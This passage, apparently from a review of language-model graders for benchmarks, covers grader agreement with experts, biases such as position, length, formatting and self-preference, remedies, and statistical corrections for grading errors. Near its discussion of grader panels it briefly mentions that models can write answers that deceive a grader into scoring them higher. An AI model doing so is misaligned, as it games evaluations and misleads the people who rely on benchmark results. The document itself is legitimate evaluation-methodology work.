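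Even the best grader could make large errors on single answers. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general methods, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

The choice of statistic can change which grader looks better. When the graders had a rubric for the structure of computer science surveys, Qwen3-Max put 80% of pairs in the right order and Qwen3-32B (reasoning off) 60%. Yet Qwen3-32B had the higher rank correlation with the experts, 0.76 against 0.67. This is probably because accuracy counts a tie as an error whenever the experts had a preference, while rank correlation penalises ties less.

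### What makes agreement more likely

A reference answer usually helps, and the gain can be very large when the task is to check a final answer:

| Task and measure | Grader | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciEx* text questions, correlation with lecturers | Mixtral | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | GPT-4V | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| LongJudgeBench long solutions, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 80% |
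| | GPT-5.2 | 71% | 82% |

On the long solutions, giving graders a reference almost removed GPT-5.2's 31-point lead over GPT-4o-mini. Chandak and colleagues found something similar with short answers, where a small grader with a reference beat a large one without. But on the clinical reviews, average accuracy fell slightly with a reference, from 52% to 50%, perhaps because graders can't use a reference to determine which of two reviews is more insightful.

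Rubrics have a similar limit. They raised average accuracy on the research reports mentioned above from 55% to 71%, but lowered it on the clinical reviews from 52% to 48%. Narrow criteria probably help most when each one names something a reader can find in the text. A criterion such as "shows insight" leaves the difficult judgement to the grader.

A stronger model is often a better grader, as in *SciEx*, but general ability is an unreliable guide. A team choosing a grader therefore has to test it on the actual task. GPT-5.2 had lower average accuracy on LongJudgeBench than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered its average from 58% to 53%. Some graders also refused to grade certain texts or could not fit the whole input, and Chen and colleagues counted these failures as errors.

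Graders also seem to agree more closely with experts on the kinds of questions they can answer well themselves. As exam-takers in *SciEx*, Mixtral did better on easy questions and GPT-4V on hard ones, and their grading followed the same pattern. Mixtral's correlation with the lecturers was 0.37 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones, while GPT-4V's was 0.63 on easy questions and 0.73 on hard ones. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a grader that can't solve a problem has trouble recognising a mistake in someone else's solution.

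GPT-4V's marks also matched the lecturers' much better on answers from the weakest model, Llava, than on answers from the strongest, Claude (0.81 versus 0.48). Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude. Dinh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V had trouble because Claude was better at the exams. But Claude's lead was only 1.2 points, so a more important reason may be that mistakes in good answers are subtler. In either case, a check on weak models' answers may overstate how well a grader will do on the next generation of models, so teams should repeat the check when stronger models arrive.

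For open design tasks, a reference can't cover every good answer, so the grader's knowledge matters more. As an inexpensive precaution, the grader could attempt the tasks before marking any answers. Experts could then focus their checking on the tasks it failed.

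## Which systematic errors do language-model graders make?

Random grading errors mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as long ones, remain in the average. Researchers call an error like this, which depends on something other than the answer's quality, a grader bias.

The usual list of biases comes from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who reported that language-model graders favor answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing, and that they are weak at marking mathematics. The graders were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, so the measured effect sizes are out of date. Later studies still use the same basic method of changing one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same, then checking whether the verdict changes.

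### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested graders for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two answers of similar quality, and showing each pair to the graders in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 usually chose the first answer. Its consistency rose to 56% when the names changed, so part of its preference was for the name "Assistant A".

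Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer graders on comparisons from the same benchmark. They also showed each pair in both orders, so a grader without position bias would choose the first answer half the time. These are some of the distances from 50%:

| Grader | Distance from 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
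| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The two most biased graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliabilities of about 0.99, so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed their bias.

A grader's position bias can also vary greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did fairly well in the table above, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on text summaries, its verdict changed with the order of the answers for 908 pairs. It chose whichever answer came second in 794 of these pairs, and it chose the first answer both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on only 142 pairs.

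*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reported negligible position bias in five graders, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Graders from 2023 always declared a tie on identical answers, so this test would have missed their position bias. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position matters most when two answers are close in quality, which is also when a ranking depends most on the grader.

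A contradiction rate above 50% when the two answers swap places is a clear sign of position bias. If a grader ignores position and picks the better answer with probability *p* each time it sees a pair, it contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) recorded a rate of 55% for a panel of older open models, which chose the first answer 78% of the time.

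The order in which a rubric lists the possible scores could affect a grader's rating, even when the grader sees only one answer at a time and so can't favor an answer for being first or second. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in rubric-based grading as well.

### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

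Recent studies disagree about whether graders still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues correlated each verdict with the difference in length between the two answers and found a correlation below 0.011 for every grader. Soumik paired 50 answers with versions nearly three times as long that contained mostly filler, and found that some of the same graders strongly preferred the longer versions.

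Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which can add headings, bullet points and bold type. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other. A fair grader would score about zero.

| Grader | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
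| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Soumik's design isolates length better because it holds the content nearly constant. In ordinary pairs, accuracy, completeness and length all vary together, so a correlation can hide a bias. But Soumik used only 50 pairs, and the filler, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, may differ from the padding in real answers. All five graders could recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the graders preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

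The formatting effect is larger, and people seem to show little of it. Two people preferred the formatted version in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, while every language-model grader except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of pairs. Some of that preference may be justified for laboratory procedures, because numbered steps are easier to follow at the bench. Soumik didn't vary tone, so these results don't show whether confident wording has a similar effect.

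In all these experiments, the graders compared answers. Length and formatting could also affect ratings of single answers, since both are visible without a comparison, but the scores above don't measure that effect.

Some benchmarks penalise length explicitly. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about computer science papers. Graders rated correctness, completeness and conciseness separately, and the team multiplied a combined score for the first two by the share of conciseness points earned. GPT-5 fell from 68.2 to 37.5 but stayed first. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from third to fifth among the six general-purpose models that read the papers as text. Such a heavy penalty for extra words would be unsuitable for procedures where detail helps.

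### Answers from the grader's own family

A language-model grader may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both graders also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers considered the evidence of bias inconclusive.

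An independent estimate of quality can help separate a grader's bias from the quality of the answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score that a grader gave its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score for the same answer. The difference is a reliable measure of bias only if the gold score is right.

Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the grader. They used four families of open models, and each family graded answers from all four. No model graded its own answers, so the experiment measures preference for relatives. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting contradictory verdicts as half a win:

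| Family that wrote the answers | Grader from the same family | Average of the other three graders | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

A simpler calculation, which compares a grader's score for its own family's answers with its average score for other families' answers, is misleading because it ignores how other graders rated those answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62% and the other families' answers 46% on average, a difference of 16 points. The same difference for Yi is about zero. Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks fair by this measure, but other graders also rated Qwen's answers highly, and graders other than Yi rated Yi's answers lowest.

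The cause may be familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and these graders assigned probabilities about twice as high to text from their own family. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, and newer models may behave differently.

Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A grader that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the grader was just as likely to choose the replacement, it had no preference for its own answer. When they repeated four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

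On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 30% and other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. Some graders favoured themselves on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, where the remaining preference was 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was about zero or slightly negative for those with up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Larger models may therefore have more real self-preference than smaller ones, though one model family is weak evidence.

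Telling a grader who wrote an answer can bias its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when graders didn't know the source. Graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

Graders may also favor their own answers in scientific tasks with single ratings, since Claude Opus 5's own score rose the most when it regraded part of BenchBench-Protocol. But with only two graders, we can't tell whether Claude Opus 5 was too generous to itself or the original grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was too harsh. Grades from experts or from other developers' models would help settle this, as they would for SciKnowEval's ranking under an OpenAI grader.

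### Leniency

A lenient grader overlooks faults that an expert would penalise. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least one of these problems on its own, but the answers it was grading misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut them to 3.

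Newer models are much better at mathematics, but they may still be lenient when they have no reference answer. In the human marking by Chandak and colleagues, the strongest grader without a reference made most of its errors by passing wrong answers. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence too. GPT-5-mini, grading its own answers on a scale from 0 to 5, gave the top mark in 78.9% of 2,284 ratings. Many of those answers were probably correct, so this isn't an error rate. But when most answers get the top mark, the scores can't show which of them are better.

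Leniency mainly affects ratings of single answers. When a grader compares two answers, it can be equally lenient with both and still pick the better one, unless it misses the fault that makes the other worse.

### The numbers on the scale

Graders also respond to the range of numbers they can use. In their November 2026 study, Kim and colleagues kept the answers, criteria and grader the same and tried 13 ranges. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100:

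normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

If the range didn't matter, each row in this selection of the results would be the same:

| Range | Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | IFEval (explicit instructions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
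| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 85.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 85.4 |

The most unusual scoring ranges caused the largest changes, such as the fall from 97.4 to 89.9 on Arena-Hard, but few benchmark designers would choose a range like 0.74 to 1.48. The more realistic change from 0–5 to 0–100 lowered the Arena-Hard score by 4.1 points and raised the MATH-500 score by 1.3, so a fixed adjustment couldn't convert scores from one range to the other.

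Scores for individual answers changed more than the averages did. On four benchmarks that require judgement (the first two in the table and two others), 19.9% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale, compared with 11.8% on four benchmarks with checkable answers. This pattern doesn't hold for every benchmark, since the rate was 9.9% on Arena-Hard and 14.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Some of these changes may come from rounding. If a grader uses whole numbers, neighbouring marks on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart, so an answer worth 88 must get either 80 or 100.

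The unusual ranges suggest a cause. With a range of 3.7 to 4.7, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90. With 6.2 to 7.2, it was 7.0, which converts to 80. The grader seems to pick a familiar number near the top of the range without adjusting fully to the maximum. A range of 1.3 to 2.04 caused few problems because the usual score of 2.0 converts to about 95.

Kim and colleagues also compared 17 graders on difficult science and mathematics questions, using the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points between the two ranges was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 3 4B it was 88%, yet given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, that grader would score the correct one higher about 87% of the time. A grader can therefore separate good answers from bad ones fairly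 well even when the level of its scores depends heavily on the scale.

Giving the grading instructions in another language can make this worse. On Arena-Hard, when GPT-5-mini received its instructions in Korean, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points between the same two ranges rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the grader to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. On MATH-500 with the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognise than "correct". Listing the permitted scores generally helped less.

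No scoring range is best for every grader and task. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of grader and dataset. Each range gave the best agreement with people in at least one combination.

Language-model graders that score in whole numbers give too many answers the same score, which hides small differences in quality. Allowing decimals may help a little. In the RPC-Bench study, Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of score with people's preferences between answers of similar length. With decimals, the average of three agreement measures rose from 0.844 to 0.854 for GPT-5, from 0.837 to 0.839 for Claude 4.5 and from 0.847 to 0.856 for Gemini 3.

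### What a bias does to a mixed benchmark

A benchmark's design determines which biases can affect it:

| Bias | Single ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | No | Yes |
| Length and formatting | Probably | Yes |
| Own or related model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Leniency | Yes | Mostly cancels |
| Range of the scale | Yes | No |

SciKnowEval, LifeSciBench and BenchBench-Protocol all grade one answer at a time, so they avoid the first bias but are open to the others.

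In a mixed benchmark, these biases affect only the open-answer scores. Suppose two models each score 80% on multiple choice, and experts would give both 60 out of 100 for their open answers. If the grader gives one model 65 because it uses more bullet points and gives the other 60, the first model leads by 72.5 to 70 when the two parts are weighted equally. Neither the multiple-choice results nor the average would show that formatting decided the order.

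If a grader adds the same amount to every model's score, the order stays the same. But leniency usually helps weak answers more, because strong answers have less room to rise. In this example, the composite score is the average of the two parts:

| | Multiple choice | Open tasks, expert | Composite with expert | Open tasks, lenient grader | Composite with lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
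| Model A | 85 | 70 | 77.5 | 95 | 90 |
| Model B | 80 | 90 | 85 | 98 | 89 |

The grader ranks the open answers correctly, but it shrinks B's lead on them from 20 points to 3. A's 5-point lead on multiple choice then puts it first overall. A benchmark that averages ranks would avoid this problem, but even a tiny bias can then swap two models that are nearly equal on a task.

### Which remedies work?

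The standard remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of grader calls. Soumik found that this method raised five graders' agreement with people on ordinary requests by 0.7 to 4.7 points. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one. LLMBar has no real ties, so every recorded tie counts as an error. When a question has a definite winner, a third opinion on conflicting verdicts may be better than a tie.

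Asking the grader to reason step by step was often more useful. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and reduced its formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. That is still a large bias, so Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before grading or telling the grader to ignore formatting.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, April 2026) tested a grader on 1,753 requests, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The grader rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, and it succeeded only if it gave the correct answer a higher score than each of the others.

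| Grader and method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one rating | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| With a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight ratings | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight ratings with an already graded example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight ratings with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight ratings with the criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings with the criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

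Averaging eight ratings gave the largest gain, and three ratings gave about 70% of it. Much of the improvement probably came from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of requests to 4.5%. Repeating the rating reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that affects every rating, such as a preference for bullet points.

The criterion was a single sentence suited to the type of request, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning was valid. It cost almost nothing and raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics by 12 points, but with eight ratings it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0% to 75.3%. A team should therefore test its criteria with the grader it plans to use.

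Calibration examples, which show the grader an answer with a score already attached, improved single ratings by one or two points but barely improved the average of eight ratings. In this study, GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself. Expert scores might help more, because they could reveal errors in the grader's own standard. Marked examples did help two models in Calderon and colleagues' replacement test.

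Another common recommendation is to grade each criterion separately. In Chen and colleagues' test for RPC-Bench, average agreement with people was 0.841 when the grader marked correctness, completeness and conciseness separately and 0.835 when it marked them together. A gain this small may not justify the extra model calls when a rubric has only three criteria. Separate grading may matter more for a rubric with 25 criteria.

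*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) helped to popularise the older idea of using several graders, which works best when they make different mistakes. In the JudgeMoE study by Liu and colleagues, combining six small graders with equal weights gave an average correlation of 0.304 with human scores, compared with 0.341 for the best single grader. This comparison slightly favours the single grader, because the team chose the best one for each task after seeing the results. Weighting the graders differently for each answer raised the combined correlation to 0.383, but the gain over the best single grader was uncertain until the team added more tasks.

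Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the grading panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel representing all four families equally. A benchmark could exclude graders from the developers whose models it tests, but this is difficult when it covers every major developer. A balanced panel is more practical, and hiding the models' names from the graders takes no extra effort.

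Graders from different developers can still share a bias. Soumik's graders from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly preferred formatted answers, so a panel of all three would have the same preference. People and models can also write answers that deceive a grader into scoring them higher, which is another reason for experts to read some of the highest-scoring answers.

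## Can known grading errors be corrected?

If a grader's mistakes are predictable, an evaluator can estimate what the scores would have been without them. The simplest case is a grader that passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. A model writes 100 gel procedures, and experts would pass 60 of them. The grader passes 54 of the 60 good procedures and 8 of the 40 bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 0.62. In general,

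observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate here is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. For a weaker model with an observed rate of 0.34, it is 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20. Grading errors had shrunk the gap between the two models from 0.40 to 0.28, because the weaker model wrote more bad procedures and so gained more from undeserved passes.

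Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, applied the same adjustment to disease screening, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. When J is 0, no formula can recover the true share of good answers from the grader's verdicts.

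If the grader has the same error rates for every model, the correction divides every gap by the same J, which leaves the order on the open tasks unchanged but can change the order in a composite. Suppose the model that is weaker on the open tasks leads by 30 points on multiple choice, and the two parts count equally. In the composite, that model wins by 1 point with the raw pass rates but loses by 5 with the corrected ones.

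### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

The usual correction for guessing is the same formula. A model that knows the answer always gets the mark, so the sensitivity is 1. A model that doesn't know guesses among *k* options and gets no mark with probability 1 − 1/*k*, which is the specificity. Substituting these values gives

share known = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Correcting for guessing reduces an accuracy of 73% on four-option questions to (0.73 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 64%. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988), a teaching module for examiners, gives the version schools use, which deducts one point for every *k* − 1 wrong answers on questions with *k* options. With 146 right and 54 wrong, the score is 146 − 54/3 = 128 out of 200, which is also 64%.

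As Frary points out, correcting for guessing can't change anyone's rank on a test where nobody skips a question. It matters more when tests have different numbers of options per question. An accuracy of 40% becomes 33% with ten options but 20% with four.

The formula assumes that each answer is either known or guessed at random from all the options. In Frary's example, someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one option each time, should get 5 right and 10 wrong. The corrected score is 5 − 10/3 = 1.67 instead of zero. Shortcuts in the options can inflate the corrected score even more. A trained model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions, and the formula would lower that only to 34%. Misconceptions make the corrected score too low. A model that confidently picks a tempting distractor does worse than chance, and the formula still deducts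 points as if it had made lucky guesses.

Frary therefore warns against reading a corrected score as an estimate of how someone would do without the options. Measuring that requires asking the questions again without options, as Sehwag and colleagues did.

### Estimating the grader's error rates

Nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity in advance. To estimate them, experts mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. The sample has random error of its own, which a reported interval ought to include. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that does this. It is the square root of the sum of three terms, divided by J:

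- observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of answers that only the grader marked
- (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of bad answers in the expert sample
- (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of good answers in the expert sample

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers from each of the two models above, and the expert sample contains 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The 95% intervals, 1.96 standard errors either side, are:

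| | Raw pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| Weaker model | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.10 |

The raw interval for the weaker model looks precise but is nowhere near the true rate of 0.20. Having the grader mark more answers reduces only the first term. Even with an unlimited number, the stronger model's corrected interval would still be ±0.07, so any further gain has to come from more expert marks or a better grader. (Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the intervals more reliable in small samples.)

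A test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar ability.

Choosing the mix of good and bad answers in the sample also helps. The weaker model's interval depends mostly on the specificity, since most of its answers are bad. By Lee and colleagues' rule, about 147 of the 200 expert marks should go to bad answers, which would narrow the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.09. An evaluator can't know which answers are bad before the experts mark them, so they would have to start with a small pilot sample and adjust the mix from there.

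A simpler option is to ignore the grader and average the experts' marks. If the experts marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the stronger model, the interval would be ±0.07, slightly narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for the correction to improve on expert marks alone. On the easier AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to improve on expert marks alone, even if the grader marks an unlimited number of answers.

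The correction is appealing because one expert-graded sample could be used for many models, but this works only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average directly and never estimates sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for sciences such as astronomy and genomics, where researchers have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For a grader, the estimate is

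grader's average on the unmarked answers − (grader's average − experts' average) on the expert sample.

The same correction works for ratings as well as pass/fail grades. Suppose a grader gives 1,000 gel procedures an average of 3.6 out of 5. Experts and the grader then both score another 100 procedures, chosen at random from the same model's output. The experts' average is 3.0 and the grader's is 3.5. The grader scores 0.5 too high on average, so the corrected average for the 1,000 is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1.

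The estimate is a little above the experts' own 3.0 because the grader's ratings suggest that the 100 procedures were slightly worse than the rest. If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the differences between grader and experts have one of 0.6, the interval is

1.96 × √(1²/1000 + 0.6²/100) ≈ 0.13,

compared with ±0.20 for the experts' marks alone.

A bad grader doesn't bias this estimate, but it can make it less precise. If the grader's ratings had nothing to do with quality, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the interval would widen to ±0.28. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this problem by giving the grader a weight, λ:

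experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the unmarked answers − grader's average on the expert sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader. The method calculates the weight from the data, so a useless grader gets a weight near 0.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has less random error than the sensitivity-specificity correction. Their formulas give these intervals for the stronger model, if experts mark 200 of its answers at random and the grader alone marks 1,000 more:

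| Method | Centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 0.62 | ±0.03 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 0.60 | ±0.08 |
| Expert marks alone | 0.60 | ±0.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 | ±0.06 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.60 | ±0.05 |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of expert marks:

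effective marks = expert marks / (1 − *r*² × (1 − expert marks / all answers)),

where *r* is the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. In this example *r*² is about 0.5, so 200 expert marks are worth about 343. Arawjo suggests using a grader only if *r*² is at least 0.4, and abandoning it below 0.2. Experts should mark at least 30 answers per model, chosen at random. Anyone who adjusts the grader's prompt must do so on other answers, or the grader will look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere.

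The correction is still needed when a grader agrees closely with experts. In Arawjo's simulations with biased graders, tests on raw ratings gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random error, so even a small bias in favour of one system looks statistically significant.

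Arawjo gives an example with simulated data. A student compares two versions of an interview coach, one of which writes more plainly, on 60 practice sessions. The grader favours long answers and puts the plain version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then marks 15 sessions for each version and finds an agreement of 0.83 with the grader. The correction, which doesn't require the student to know that length caused the bias, puts the plain version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The simulated improvement was 1.5 points, which the grader's bias had almost exactly cancelled.

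### When the correction makes things worse

That example worked because each version had its own expert marks. Sharing one set of error rates between models is cheaper, but a grader may be more lenient towards one of them, for instance because it wrote the answers itself. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects, with Mistral Large as the grader. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

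| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Shared sensitivity-specificity correction | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the grader had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw grades put Gemma behind Qwen, although Gemma was the better model. The shared correction enlarged that error by dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38, which gives about −33. The resulting interval, from −49 to −19, would have convinced most readers that Qwen was far better.

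Using separate samples gave the right direction but still overstated Gemma's lead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. These steps don't prevent every error. In mathematics, the two values of J weren't significantly different, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie into a clear win for Qwen.

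Separate samples for each model would require a lot of expert marking on a benchmark the size of SciKnowEval. Thirty answers from each of 26 models would need 780 expert marks for a single task. Feng and colleagues published no expert ratings of the models' answers, so nobody can apply either correction to their results without collecting some.

The expert sample can also differ from the answers being tested. Suppose an evaluator uses the stronger model's sample to correct the weaker model's score. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the grader's 0.02 overestimate for the stronger model, giving 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32, far above the true 0.20. The sensitivity-specificity correction would still give 0.20, because it depends on how often the grader accepts good and bad answers, not on how many of each the sample contains. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

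Neither method works if the error rates change, as they might when the test answers are longer or contain subtler mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which requires enough expert marks in each group. Ratings with several levels also need more data. On a five-point scale, the sensitivity-specificity method has to estimate how often each of the 25 combinations of expert and grader rating occurs. Prediction-powered inference is simpler when only the average matters.

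Both methods also treat the experts as correct, so even a perfect correction would reproduce any mistakes in their marks.

### The uncertainty that remains

Even with perfect grading, a score would vary with the choice of questions. For multiple choice, the standard error is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions). For ratings or partial credit, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). If the ratings of SciKnowEval's 74 chemistry procedures had a standard deviation of 0.8, a model's average would have a 95% interval of about ±0.18, so many of the differences between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

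These formulas usually make the error bars far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In an extreme case, a model that gets 30 out of 30 has a standard error of zero, which implies that it could never make a mistake. For the same score, the Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for small pass-or-fail tests, runs from 89% to 100%.

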